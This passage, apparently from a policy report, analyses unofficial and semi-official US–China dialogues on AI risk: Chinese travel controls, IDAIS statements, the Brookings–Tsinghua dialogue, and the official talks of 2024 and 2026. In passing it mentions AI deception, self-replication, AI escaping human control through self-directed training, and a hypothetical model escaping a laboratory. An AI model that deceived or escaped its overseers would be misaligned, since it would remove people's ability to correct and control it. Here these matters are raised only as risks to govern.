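Holding the dialogue in Europe or Singapore avoids China's rules for hosts but not its rules for travellers. A State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen who has broken export-control or technology-trade rules from leaving China if the violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The authorities need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Anyone who writes an invitation letter for a traveller is responsible for its accuracy and must help the authorities check it.

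Two Chinese lawyers, Song and Guan (2026), point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation does not create a general requirement to get permission before leaving the country, although The New Indian Express called the restrictions "sweeping" in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). An academic who has broken no rule should be able to travel as before. But researchers who discuss advanced AI with foreigners may worry about where the authorities draw the line on technology exports, and stay at home or say less.

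Separate travel restrictions already apply to some AI specialists. In *怕都跑去美國？*, Huang (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies had needed permission to travel since earlier in the year. By September, the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. Similar limits had previously applied mainly to managers of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some top scholars. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a blanket ban, and it is not known how often the authorities refuse permission.

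These controls matter for dialogues because people from companies such as Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun have signed IDAIS statements. If such a person needs permission to attend a meeting in London, the state can keep them away by refusing it, without sending an official or contacting the convenor, who may learn only that the guest is unavailable. It is not publicly known whether any Chinese scientist has missed an AI safety dialogue for this reason, or whether Chinese signatories ask their employers before signing.

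Travel controls weaken the case for meeting on neutral ground, which Guest and colleagues recommend. A meeting in Shanghai needs Chinese approval as an event, but researchers at Chinese companies can attend without leaving the country. Foreign guests must then be willing to travel to China, and the Chinese rules on foreign officials apply.

### What the Chinese partners chose

The Chinese partners have said little about why they co-host meetings or why officials meet the scientists in separate sessions. One likely motive for hosting appears in official guidance from CAST, which tells learned societies that international meetings in China should increase the country's say in the global scientific agenda. Singer and colleagues similarly think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, and less out of worry about AI safety. A dialogue that brings Turing Award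 winners to Beijing serves this purpose even if the government adopts none of its proposals.

The organizers may have chosen Shanghai in 2025 because many experts and senior officials were already coming to the city for the World AI Conference. Before the conference, Geoffrey Hinton, on what seems to have been his first visit to China, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Yao also attended the meeting. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts mention AI safety but do not specify which risks the participants discussed.

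A well-placed Chinese partner can arrange meetings like these. An American convenor would struggle to get an hour with a Politburo member, and no serving official of that rank is likely to attend three days of technical talks. In exchange for this access, the Chinese government controls who gets such a meeting and what the public learns about it.

Publishing a statement in Chinese, as CHAI did with the Oxford text, lets officials quote it without arranging a translation and makes the Chinese signatories publicly responsible for wording that their colleagues can read. But the Chinese and English versions can differ. For example, CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that this reflects the different priorities of its domestic and foreign audiences.

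Fu Ying's role shows why a former official can be useful to both sides. In February 2025, she announced CnAISDA in an English-language newspaper and called for cooperation on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source AI models, and many of the best ones are Chinese. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. This put her at odds with Yoshua Bengio, who helped found the dialogue series whose statements she has signed. She may have believed her argument, but it also suited Chinese industry.

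### Do state ties restrict participants or help their ideas travel?

Close ties to the state could make a dialogue less candid, or they could help its ideas reach the government without an official in the room. Guest and colleagues shared the concern about candor but did not think it justified excluding Chinese participants. The approval rules support that concern, because a professor who needs the ministry's permission to attend the next meeting has a reason to avoid trouble at this one.

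The statements are evidence that the limits are not very tight, at least on this subject. Chinese signatories endorsed the Beijing text's red lines and its trade penalties for countries with weak rules. Those penalties go beyond the UN-centred cooperation that Chinese officials usually promote and could be costly for China.

Some of the same people have said even stronger things in public. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and said that if people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and that he signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

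However, a Chinese scientist can warn about AI without contradicting the government. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the UN said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of reckless competition between countries. The IDAIS statements' demands apply to every country, so signing them did not mean criticising China in particular. A text that opposed a specific Chinese policy, such as the military's use of AI, would be a harder test of whether Chinese scientists can disagree with the government.

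The best-known signatories may also have more freedom than most. Yao has received a letter from Xi, and Fu has held senior office. A young researcher at the same meeting could be much more careful, and would not have to sign anything. The statements therefore show that eminent Chinese scientists can endorse strong text, but they are weak evidence of how freely the other participants spoke.

Better evidence supports the idea that state ties help transmission. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris in February 2025 called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines". It also proposed "early warning thresholds" for any AI system that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. Both ideas had appeared in IDAIS statements the year before, red lines in Beijing and early-warning thresholds in Venice. Yao and Xue, whose institutes hosted the Paris event, had both signed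 IDAIS texts.

CnAISDA's document contains the clearest trace of IDAIS language in a text from a government-backed body, and no serving official had to take part in the drafting. But CnAISDA does not make policy. The Chinese version of the document also omits the word "thresholds" and refers only to giving early warning, so the idea may be less precise for government readers.

Ideas may also have moved from China into the dialogue. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a report that described AI safety as a global public good, with Xue as lead drafter. The Venice statement used the same phrase in its title two months later. The Chinese participants could have brought it to the dialogue, or both groups may have taken it from wider debates. If the phrase came from China, outsiders who find it in a later Chinese policy could wrongly credit the dialogue.

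The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework is another possible case. Its red lines and warning indicators cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. These overlap with four of the five red lines from Beijing. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. But Western companies had published similar frameworks, and Concordia compares the laboratory's work to them.

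One documented case of an idea entering China began at an intergovernmental summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, where AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to join them at the time. Seven months later, a Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry released its own commitments, whose signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues regard this as an international idea that took a Chinese form. However, the Chinese commitments were vaguer about extreme risks, and the July 2025 version still did not define the "frontier" risks it mentioned.

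Academics can also reach China's leaders directly. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Three months later, Zheng said publicly that AI able to direct its own training could go beyond human control. A professor like Zheng may be more useful to a dialogue than a mid-level official for getting ideas to top leaders.

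Required paperwork is a more limited channel to the government. Tsinghua's organisers must tell the authorities about a meeting's topics and participants in advance and submit a summary afterwards. Someone in government therefore receives at least an outline, although it may stay on file in the international affairs office and never reach anyone who works on AI.

Most American participants lack such ties. A dialogue that excludes officials from both countries may still inform the Chinese government through Xue or CAICT, while its American members work at universities with no comparable link to the White House. A convenor could reduce this imbalance by inviting former or serving American officials without inviting more Chinese ones.

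### Chinese scholars on Track 2

Chinese scholars who write about these dialogues seem less concerned about officials taking part than Western convenors are. In June 2024, soon after the first official US–China talks on AI, Xu and Sun (2024) argued in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that unofficial talks were still needed. Sun Chenghao is a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, and Xu Yanzi worked at an American think tank. They use the terms Track 1.5 and Track 2 as USIP does, and see the advantage of Track 2 as allowing more flexible discussion of new or sensitive issues.

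Xu and Sun objected mainly to the choice of non-officials. Most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI had been foreign policy and military specialists, with few scientists or people from industry, and Xu and Sun thought this kept attention on geopolitical rivalry. They thought scientists could make the talks less political and work on concrete problems such as safety tests. They also preferred technical discussion to an "alarmist attitude" about existential risk, a position quite different from Yao's warnings and the early IDAIS statements.

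By their argument, a convenor should worry about which experts attend at least as much as about whether an official does. A meeting of retired generals and strategists would be Track 2 but could still resemble a negotiation.

CISS returned to the subject in a May 2026 podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), after Xi and Donald Trump had agreed to resume official talks on AI. CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, spoke with three people experienced in Track 2: Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, Yao Xu of Fudan University and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute. One segment was titled "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" The Chinese title on Fudan's page for the episode is blunter, with "empty talk" in place of "talking".

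CISS introduced the episode by suggesting that keeping channels of communication open may itself reduce risk. By that standard, a dialogue can succeed without changing any government's policy, and the case for including officials to carry its results home is weaker. Other segments covered the need for shared terminology, a trend towards more institutionalised AI dialogue, and the first-hand experience that industry can bring to Track 2. Alibaba's leading AI specialists, who have that experience, were by then among those who needed official permission to travel.

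## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue: former officials and the path to official talks

CISS, the Tsinghua centre behind that podcast, has run a Track 2 dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. It covers AI in national security, especially in weapons. The American team relies on former rather than serving officials. Its members link the dialogue to a 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. If they are right, this is a much clearer case of ideas passing from a dialogue to governments than anything known about IDAIS, and it did not require serving officials to take part.

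### Origins and members

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said in a public webinar, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), that the founders were worried about an AI arms race. By about 2018, the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, and people in both Beijing and Washington were talking about such a race. The two countries trusted each other little and rarely discussed the subject. Meserole and his colleagues feared that each would misread what the other was building. They chose a two-country format because they believed that nuclear norms had first emerged between the superpowers and then spread.

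In July 2019, CISS held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum. According to Xiao Qian of CISS, Brookings then proposed a dialogue to Fu Ying, and the first round took place in October. By January 2025 the teams had held eleven rounds, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Its funders were the Berggruen Institute, which later co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest.

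Colin Kahl, who headed the American delegation at the time of the webinar, had been undersecretary of defense for policy under Biden. Two other American participants had also worked in government. Ryan Hass had helped run a state visit by Xi, and David Edelman had spent years on a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. The Chinese participants included Xiao, her CISS colleague Dong Ting, and Lu Chuanying, who was then at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

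Xiao also described a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who hold their own meetings and contribute to the project, although not all of them attend every round. She did not name them, so it is unclear how many work for bodies close to the army or the ministries.

### Former officials instead of serving ones

A convenor might prefer a former official like Kahl. He knew how the Pentagon makes decisions about weapons and who there might want to hear a new idea. He could also discuss a hypothetical military accident with Chinese academics without anyone taking his remarks as American policy, which would have been difficult while he was in office.

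Former officials can carry ideas back to government informally. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes how this worked at a meeting in May 2024. The article does not identify the convenor, so the meeting may not have been part of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but its subject and methods were similar. One American participant was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The American team met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to meet them again afterwards. An anonymous participant, also a former official, said that people in their position can "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped that the Chinese did something similar.

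This arrangement gives officials two chances to influence a dialogue, whereas the officials in Beijing heard from the IDAIS scientists only after the scientists had agreed on a text. A Pentagon official who meets the team beforehand can suggest questions or warn that the government has already rejected an idea. The meetings may also make participants less independent, because those who want to keep them have a reason not to embarrass their hosts.

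Personal contacts are also less dependable than an official post. Kahl served under Biden, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency ten days after the webinar. Many of the people Kahl could most easily have called would have left government around then. A conversation over a beer also leaves no record, so outsiders cannot check what the former official passed on or whether anyone used it.

Former officials are harder to tell from serving ones on the Chinese side. The unnamed participant recalled an argument about acceptable error rates in which "a Chinese official" suggested a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether that would mean one dead American. He may have been joking. The participant may also have used "official" loosely. If the man was a serving official, the meeting was Track 1.5 despite its label, and the discussion was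 not especially polite even with him present.

The same person assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but did not mind, because an intelligence report might reach the Chinese government faster than an academic's memo. Even if a convenor invites no officials, then, one side's government may still receive reports of the discussion.

### Memos, scenarios and a glossary

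For the first few years, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about their dialogue. Meserole thought this took pressure off the discussions and helped build trust, as did dinners and private conversations between sessions. IDAIS, by contrast, issued a public statement after its first meeting.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail were among the most useful. If a country believes that its rival does not understand these failures and will quickly deploy unsafe weapons, it has a reason to cut corners to keep up. A memo showing that the rival does understand them weakens that reason.

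The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, began with simple scenarios, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by accident. Others involved disinformation or nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, Chinese and American participants sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

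Participants in the Thailand series used similar exercises, with countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one, a weapon killed a foreign pilot because its algorithm made a mistake. Participants realised that in a tense period neither country would believe it was an accident. According to the unnamed American, this persuaded the Chinese members to go beyond broad principles and discuss testing standards and how to investigate accidents.

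The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had trouble with vocabulary from the start, so they began writing a glossary. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American side reports that the teams discussed the first six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality", in Munich in February 2024. They compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published, rather than trying to agree on one definition of each term. This brought official positions into the discussion without requiring an official to present them.

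The teams published the glossary in August 2024. Xiao said they had taken encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of work. Dong, who joined the terminology group in 2023, found disagreements over phrases such as "meaningful human control" useful in themselves because they showed how the two sides understood risk.

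### What carries over to dialogues among scientists

Most of the known participants specialise in security or foreign policy, not machine learning. Sun Chenghao, himself at CISS, and Xu Yanzi criticised this kind of membership when they asked for more scientists in Track 2. The methods would still suit scientists. For example, a group worried about loss of control could discuss a model that had escaped from a laboratory without naming the laboratory's country.

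The dialogue offers less support for the claim that excluding officials produces bolder texts. By early 2024 the teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". These are modest positions, and governments favour the word "appropriate". Former officials and security scholars may be used to asking what a government could accept, even when no serving official is present.

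The choice of experts also affected which dangers the teams took seriously. Hass noticed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human cognitive abilities). Lu did not expect current methods to lead to it. Xiao pointed out that Chinese experts disagree fiercely about this and that some scientists strongly believe it is coming. Andrew Yao's warnings about extinction suggest that the conversation might have been very different with more computer scientists on the Chinese team.

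Ideas about nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to turn into policy, because a government can decide for itself that a machine will never launch its missiles. Most of the limits the IDAIS scientists want would require governments to regulate private companies, which have money and lobbyists.

### The agreement to talk, November 2023

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met in California and endorsed official talks on AI. The unnamed participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven results without Track 2 dialogues. The participant argued that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders.

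The participant was crediting their own kind of work, and was referring to Track 2 dialogues in general, not to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Brookings was more cautious, saying the teams had kept a low profile partly "to help lay a path" for the two governments to deal with each other directly. This describes the teams' aim, not whether they achieved it.

Governments had other reasons to put AI on the agenda that autumn. ChatGPT had made the technology a political subject a year earlier. Two weeks before the summit, China and the United States had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so their officials already had an agreed text on AI risks. The two leaders also needed subjects they could show progress on during a difficult period in relations. The dialogues may have made AI seem a safer subject to propose, but establishing that would require testimony from an official who prepared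 the summit.

### The Geneva talks, May 2024

The official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House summary, two officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials joined them. The Chinese delegation came from the Foreign Ministry, four other government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation.

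Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the two governments had prepared to discuss different subjects. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on AI chips. The meeting produced no joint statement or cooperation project.

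Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a different account of the American team. According to the paper, generalists from the National Security Council and the diplomatic service staffed the channel, and both governments lacked institutions with technical capacity and authority over the most advanced models. The White House summary doesn't settle the matter because it names only the two leaders. The Commerce Department's presence is also ambiguous, since the department housed the US AI Safety Institute but also administered export controls. China's delegation included the science and industry ministries. The delegations therefore differed most clearly in who led them and what those leaders wanted.

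The Geneva meeting shows that officials affect a dialogue in ways other than hedging. Diplomats are responsible for the whole relationship between their countries, so they have reason to raise other disputes in a meeting about AI. A Chinese professor has little to gain from spending a day on export controls with an American professor who cannot change them. But only people with a government's authority could have traded concessions or made commitments at Geneva. Singer reports that the United States rejected a "chips for safety" bargain in 2024 and thinks that it should reject one again.

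An official's ministry may therefore matter more to a convenor than their official status. An engineer who tests models for a state institute and a diplomat who manages relations with Washington would affect a scientists' meeting very differently. A convenor of Track 1.5 talks can at least ask for the engineer by name.

The talks also cast doubt on how well the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had prepared the two governments. By then the dialogue had run for nine rounds, and shortly before the official meeting Brookings had suggested that the governments discuss military AI, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. Yet Hass, speaking in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", with each side expecting a different agenda.

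### The nuclear statement, November 2024

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

At the Brookings webinar two months later, Kahl said that the teams had agreed on this principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. He implied a connection but did not say that the dialogue had caused the presidents' statement. Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and traced the progress on nuclear weapons to the publication of the glossary. Both men had an interest in the dialogue's reputation.

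The dates fit Kahl's account, since Brookings reported in spring 2024, before the Geneva talks, that the teams shared this understanding. Forrest's version is less convincing, because the glossary appeared only three months before the Lima meeting and none of the six terms discussed in Munich was specifically about nuclear decisions.

In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter AI Safety in China credits officials with the nuclear agreement, describing it as a product of the Geneva talks. That may be right, but the White House summary of those talks does not mention nuclear weapons, so this claim too relies mainly on the order of events.

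The principle was already part of American policy. In 2022, when Kahl headed its policy office, the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Former officials may therefore have brought the idea from the American government to the dialogue, rather than the government getting it from the dialogue.

It is unclear what persuaded Beijing. Chinese experts who had discussed the principle for years before the agreement could have explained to their own officials that the Americans meant it and that accepting it would require China to give up little. But China also had its own reasons to avoid a nuclear war started by a software error, and the statement included no inspections or other means of checking compliance. The dialogue may have made the agreement easier to reach, but as far as is known, no Chinese official has publicly said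 that it did.

### Official talks resume in 2026

The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, and the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued. A practical advantage of excluding serving officials is that participants do not have to leave when a president does.

Official talks returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from malicious non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. The White House made no formal announcement at that point, and Trump told Fox News that it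 was hard to set up guardrails with a competitor.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 20 September, he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The new channel therefore began among economic officials, who also deal with disputes over chips and tariffs.

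Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, after which both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Despite years of unofficial work on a glossary, they had not settled on a name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House believed the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) continued to use "artificial intelligence". The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also differ on when the next exchange is due, with "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

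The summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts welcomed new working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. By mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

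Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which convenes the Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy. He expected the governments to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain because, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and later only of major operations. Either version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

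The wider relationship remained difficult. The United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Trump also rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). It is unclear whether the new dialogue held its own session in November or the leaders' meeting took its place.

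Some of the official agenda resembles what unofficial participants had recommended. Just before the Beijing summit in May, Xiao Qian called for technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November both were on the governments' list. However, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University recommended incident reporting the same week as Xiao, so the idea was already circulating among Chinese experts. Bessent had also been alarmed by new models that could find security flaws missed for decades, and warned of large-scale attacks on American banks. His alarm probably did more to restart the talks than any unofficial meeting.

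### Whether official talks make officials more useful elsewhere

A working official channel removes one reason to invite officials to unofficial talks. When the governments are not speaking, meeting in a private capacity may be the only way for an American official to hear a Chinese counterpart think aloud. Once the governments are negotiating, officials can ask each other directly. A careless remark at unofficial talks would also be riskier for them, because the other side could bring it up at the next round of negotiations.

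But the channel also gives officials a place to use the dialogue's ideas, which the stalled peace talks in Yemen and Syria did not. An official preparing for the next session on AI can use a tested scenario or a draft definition, and can tell scientists which question the negotiators are stuck on.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the official. Bessent's negotiators already have a channel to Beijing and would add little to a scientists' meeting except caution. Staff who test models may not be included in the official talks. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about evaluating AI models often lack the power to make decisions. It names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, as the largest source of such expertise in the American government, and notes that the Treasury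 has traditionally had little to do with AI. Inviting technical staff to an unofficial dialogue could let them meet their Chinese counterparts while the trade officials negotiate.

Serving officials would be easier to include while relations are good. They are most needed in unofficial talks when formal contact has broken down, which is also when their superiors are least likely to let them attend. A dialogue that depends on them could lose them then. Brookings and CISS kept meeting through such a period, and former officials could still pass on what they heard if someone in government was willing to listen.

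### Doubts in Washington and the participants' replies

Hass has heard sceptics of Track 2, both while he was in government and since he left, question whether people without government posts can advance discussions of this kind. Edelman replied, in his conversation with Hass for Brookings, that such people explore ideas, not policies. He said serving officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and rely on others for both. He conceded that a Track 2 dialogue can never claim better access than official talks, but hoped it could offer better ideas.

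Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with some rounds that seem to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. This is plausible, but it makes the dialogue hard to judge, because after several fruitless years its supporters can always say that an advance may still come.

Former American officials have also been sceptical of official talks with China on AI, according to Singer. The first round had achieved little, and there was still a risk that China would ask for chips in exchange for safety measures. Unofficial participants face less of that risk because they have no chips to offer.

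Another concern is that the Americans may give away more than they learn. Schneider acknowledged at the 2025 webinar that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the dialogue's participants were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. Shanahan said he "understands completely" why people are pessimistic about unofficial talks, and that he enters every meeting with his "eyes wide open". His unnamed colleague thought the talks were partly meant to let the Chinese government know what the Americans thought about weapons accidents.

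When a journalist at the webinar asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. A serving officer could have given a more authoritative answer, though perhaps only by repeating published policy. Edelman regards the participants' distance from government as an advantage, because governments keep "total deniability" and can take up an idea or drop it. They would find it harder to disown an idea that one of their officials had helped to develop.

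## Other Western convenors: governments informed, or officials at the table

Governments can know about a dialogue without sending anyone to it, which preserves the "total deniability" that Edelman values. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, brokered talks of this kind in Geneva in 2023. The China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which began the same year, is supposed to include officials, but reports of its latest session describe officials only on the Chinese side.

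### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met secretly in Geneva with representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. The Financial Times disclosed the meetings in January 2024, citing several people who knew about them. Given who took part, the talks were probably Track 2. However, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises the Financial Times report without naming the other Chinese institutions. Some of them may have been as close to a ministry as CAICT is.

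According to DailyAI, which also drew on the Financial Times, three of China's largest technology companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend. One of the newspaper's sources said that international standards were impossible "without an agreement between this group of actors", and that others would follow more easily once the group agreed. That is a strong claim about a group that apparently included three Western developers and none of their main Chinese competitors. An Anthropic researcher could take a proposal directly to the people who train the company's models, while a Tsinghua professor was better placed to take it to a ministry.

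The only evidence that governments knew about the talks comes from a negotiator who was present and declined to be named. The negotiator said the organisers had briefed officials from the White House, Britain and China beforehand. It is unclear what they told the officials, or whether the officials suggested topics or heard the results. The Chinese embassy in London told the newspaper that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance, which neither confirms nor denies the negotiator's account.

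If the account is right, the Shaikh Group treated the governments more evenly than the IDAIS organisers did, since the reported IDAIS briefings of serving national officials all took place in China. Telling Washington in advance also made it harder for anyone there to accuse the American participants of going behind the government's back. But a briefing before a meeting lets officials object, and a convenor would probably cancel talks that the White House opposed, so informing governments can be a mild form of vetting.

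Participants said that the talks had let both sides discuss the risks of AI and encourage investment in safety research. They ultimately aimed to find a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. The Financial Times also reported that policy proposals from the talks fed into discussions around a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British summit at Bletchley Park that November. If so, the proposals reached official discussions without officials attending the talks, but the newspaper did not identify a proposal that either meeting adopted. The participants published no joint text to compare with that of the Oxford scientists, who met the same October.

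### The China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue

The third session of the Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, a month before Xi's state visit to Washington. The hosts were the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American non-profit. About 40 people attended. The second session was more than two years earlier, on 13 June 2024, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

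The Chinese participants came from government departments, local governments, think tanks and universities. Liu Haixing, head of the International Department, gave the keynote. Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* describes the Americans as figures from the "strategic and business community" and names only John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees.

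It is unclear whether any serving American official came. Feng's opening sentence refers to "government officials, scholars and business representatives from both countries", but the rest of the article describes only Chinese officials. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, mentions officials and former officials without giving their nationality. The Chinese hosts wanted to show that relations were improving, so they would have had good reason to name an American official. No account names one, which suggests that nobody senior attended.

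If no American officials came, the session was Track 1.5 for China and in effect Track 2 for the United States. It would still count as Track 1.5 under USIP's definition, which requires some serving officials but does not specify their nationality. But Chinese officials would have heard the American participants directly, while the American government would have had to rely on those participants' accounts.

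The choice of Chinese host may have contributed to this. The International Department belongs to the party, not the government, and has traditionally managed relations with foreign political parties. No American agency has the same job, so the Asia Society had no obvious official to seat opposite Liu.

AI was on the agenda, but the published accounts barely mention it. According to Newsgd, participants called for cooperation in several fields, including healthcare, AI and food security. Liu's own list, as Feng relays it, included trade, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement, but not AI. The day before the session, the American delegates met Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body. Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026) does not mention AI in its summary of Wang's remarks. The Americans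 spoke of guarding against "risks such as those posed by artificial intelligence", but the published summary does not specify which risks.

None of these accounts mentions a joint text. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a summary of a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, says earlier sessions proposed measures to strengthen cooperation, including in technology, but does not list the measures.

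The Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy was much more open. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese co-host, the China-U.S. Green Fund, kept the October 2025 discussions off the record but published the names of the delegates and an agreement that called for red lines and a dialogue on loss of control.

This contrast fits the claim that officials weaken texts, but it is poor evidence for it. The Track 1.5 Dialogue covered the whole relationship between the two countries, so AI shared the agenda with trade and public health. The two presidents were about to meet, which gave participants a reason to leave any announcement to them. Because almost everything known about the session comes from Chinese state media or the party, the discussions may also have been more specific than the public record suggests. The Asia Society did have specific ideas, since its own paper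 on the coming official AI talks discusses in detail which agencies should take part.

The format offered access. Two Chinese scholars explained its value to Feng. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University said that such a dialogue can carry "frontline assessments and feasible proposals" to the departments that make decisions. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, thought that talking about AI could lay the groundwork for practical cooperation. Both were describing what the dialogue might do. The governments had already agreed in May to hold official talks on AI, so the idea cannot have come from the August session, though the session may have helped officials prepare.

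### How many dialogues there are

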